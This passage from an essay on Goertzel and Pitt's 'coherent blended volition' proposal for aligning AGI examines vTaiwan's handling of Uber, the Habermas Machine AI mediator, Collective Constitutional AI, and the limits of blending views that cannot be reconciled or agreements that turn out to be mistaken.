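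People at the meeting could also press for facts that voting on statements in the poll could not establish, such as whether the insurance Uber advertised existed. One man asked which insurer provided the advertised NT$20 million of cover. Uber's representatives couldn't tell him, and its adviser promised to send the policy to the minister's office.

On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. From that July taxis no longer had to be yellow, and the new rules allowed high-end services that took bookings by app, as long as they didn't undercut existing fares. The result looks like a blend, because it kept the convenience that Uber's customers wanted and the protected income that taxi drivers needed, and changed the rules for both sides.

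The new arrangement did not settle the dispute with Uber straight away. Tang said that Uber had agreed to pay taxes, display its registration and provide insurance statements, but that UberX had not yet done so. A court ruled in November 2015 that the ministry couldn't ban Uber outright, but a higher court reversed that ruling three months later, according to FPRI. In December 2016 the legislature raised the fines, which disappointed Uber, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). In May 2019 Uber complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 comments about another regulation that the public had left on the government's own participation website.

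Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the meter. Tang presents this as the outcome of the agreement, but the fines may have contributed as much. While the law was weak, Uber could accept the blend in August and keep operating as before. Once operating illegally became expensive, it had much less reason to hold out. An acceptance condition works badly when one party is comfortable with the result of not agreeing, and discussion doesn't change that result.

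vTaiwan itself lost influence. It had helped more than 200,000 people to take part in shaping 26 pieces of national legislation, according to Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*. But its co-creator Jason Hsu told a reporter that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt the results. The Computational Democracy Project notes that officials from the relevant agencies did have to take part, which is a much lighter obligation. Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, as People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* explains.

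An AGI developer would be in the government's position, because it could consult people carefully and then train the system on something else. Goertzel and Pitt say very little about what would compel anyone to use a blend, though they say a good deal about how people might reach one.

### AI as a mediator

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose using discussion tools to align governments, companies and eventually AGI with the "will of humanity". They define this will as every person's considered preferences over all possible futures, which they picture as a table with a row for each person. They chose not to limit it to preferences that are coherent or that people reached together. They also take no firm position on how to turn the table into a single decision, which blending was meant to do.

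In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in *Science* of an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system puts forward those most likely to win the group's support. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the machine revises it.

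The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased, and many participants moved towards a shared position. The best statements included points from dissenters while respecting the majority view. The researchers got the same result in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in Britain.

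This is closer to CBV than Polis is, because criticism changes the text. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, and an experienced professional might have done better than the machine. Preferring one statement to another is also a weaker test than Goertzel and Pitt's, since Omar could prefer the machine's draft to a human's and still think that neither contained enough of his view. And because the members communicated through the machine, they had little chance to form the bonds that scenario work depends on.

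Collective Constitutional AI tested the last step, in which an AI takes its principles from the public. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a written constitution and trained a language model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. In a 2024 comparison, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the model trained on the staff's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

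Ordinary people can therefore influence how a real system behaves without making it less capable. But the participants approved the principles one at a time and never had to fit them together, so the constitution is closer to a list of popular statements than to a blend. Researchers decided which statements to merge and how to word them for training, so, as in Taiwan, the people who edited the text had some power over the outcome.

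Later projects have used these tools outside the laboratory. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, a far larger share of the population than took part in Taiwan, cast more than a million votes on Polis about the area's future, and AI tools helped summarise the results. Konya and others (2025) describe a harder case, in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked between April and July 2024 on joint statements, including demands to world leaders. A process that combined language models with rounds of online dialogue produced statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported.

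The agreement is remarkable because it was reached during the war, but the participants had already devoted themselves to peace. An AGI's goals would have to be acceptable to people who would never have joined, and a result from volunteers is weak evidence of what those people would accept.

A mediator's influence is easier to test. Researchers could give the same opinions to several AI mediators with different instructions and see whether the groups accept different statements. If each group accepts whatever its own mediator drafts, acceptance mostly measures the mediator's drafting skill. The page on the UberX poll gives a reason to expect some effect. It selects small sets of comments from the same poll by popularity, representation and diversity, and each method brings out different views.

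### Views that don't blend

Some people hold a view that fundamentally requires another view to be rejected. A slaveholder may accept only a blend that keeps slavery, and an abolitionist only one that ends it. The acceptance condition treats both demands alike, so no blend is possible unless one of them changes. CBV then either produces nothing or pressures the abolitionist to accept a blend that contains "enough" of her view, such as better treatment for slaves.

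Goertzel and Pitt's own example, apartheid, is a test of this. Someone whose essential belief was that white people should rule could not have found enough of that belief in a democratic South Africa. Many white South Africans accepted the settlement anyway, and presumably some of them had discovered that they cared more about safety and property than about ruling. Discussion can help people discover such things about themselves. A mediator can also try to decide for them, by announcing that they really want safety, which is very close to what Goertzel disliked in CEV. Under CBV, the people being described can at least say that the mediator is wrong.

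If people who still reject the blend after a long discussion can block it, CBV gives the most stubborn party a veto. If they can't, someone has set the threshold for agreement below unanimity, and the minority loses the protection that distinguished the blend from an average. Guaranteed basic rights would protect enslaved people without anyone's agreement, but the authority for those rights would come from outside the discussion.

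### Agreement that is mistaken

A group can fully meet the acceptance condition and still be wrong. Ruth and Omar might agree that coached parents teach as well as the AI does, then find ten years later that half the children can't do long division. Their blend depends on this belief, so both of them want it to be true and can easily miss the error in a discussion.

Scenario work offers some protection if participants include futures in which their own plan fails. They could also agree beforehand on evidence that would reopen the question, such as reading scores at age nine. CEV is supposed to catch such errors by predicting what people would think if they knew more. Under CBV, an error lasts at least until somebody notices it. That is tolerable for a school policy that the town can change next year, but much more dangerous for a goal that a self-modifying AGI will protect against change.

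Repeating the discussion every few years has the same problem as updating CAV's goals, because parents whom the AI has coached for a decade may have got their idea of good teaching from it. Separate groups that include people from towns that never used the coaching could hold some of the later discussions without an AI mediator. If those groups rejected a blend that the people coached by the AI accepted, the town would have a reason to distrust the blend.
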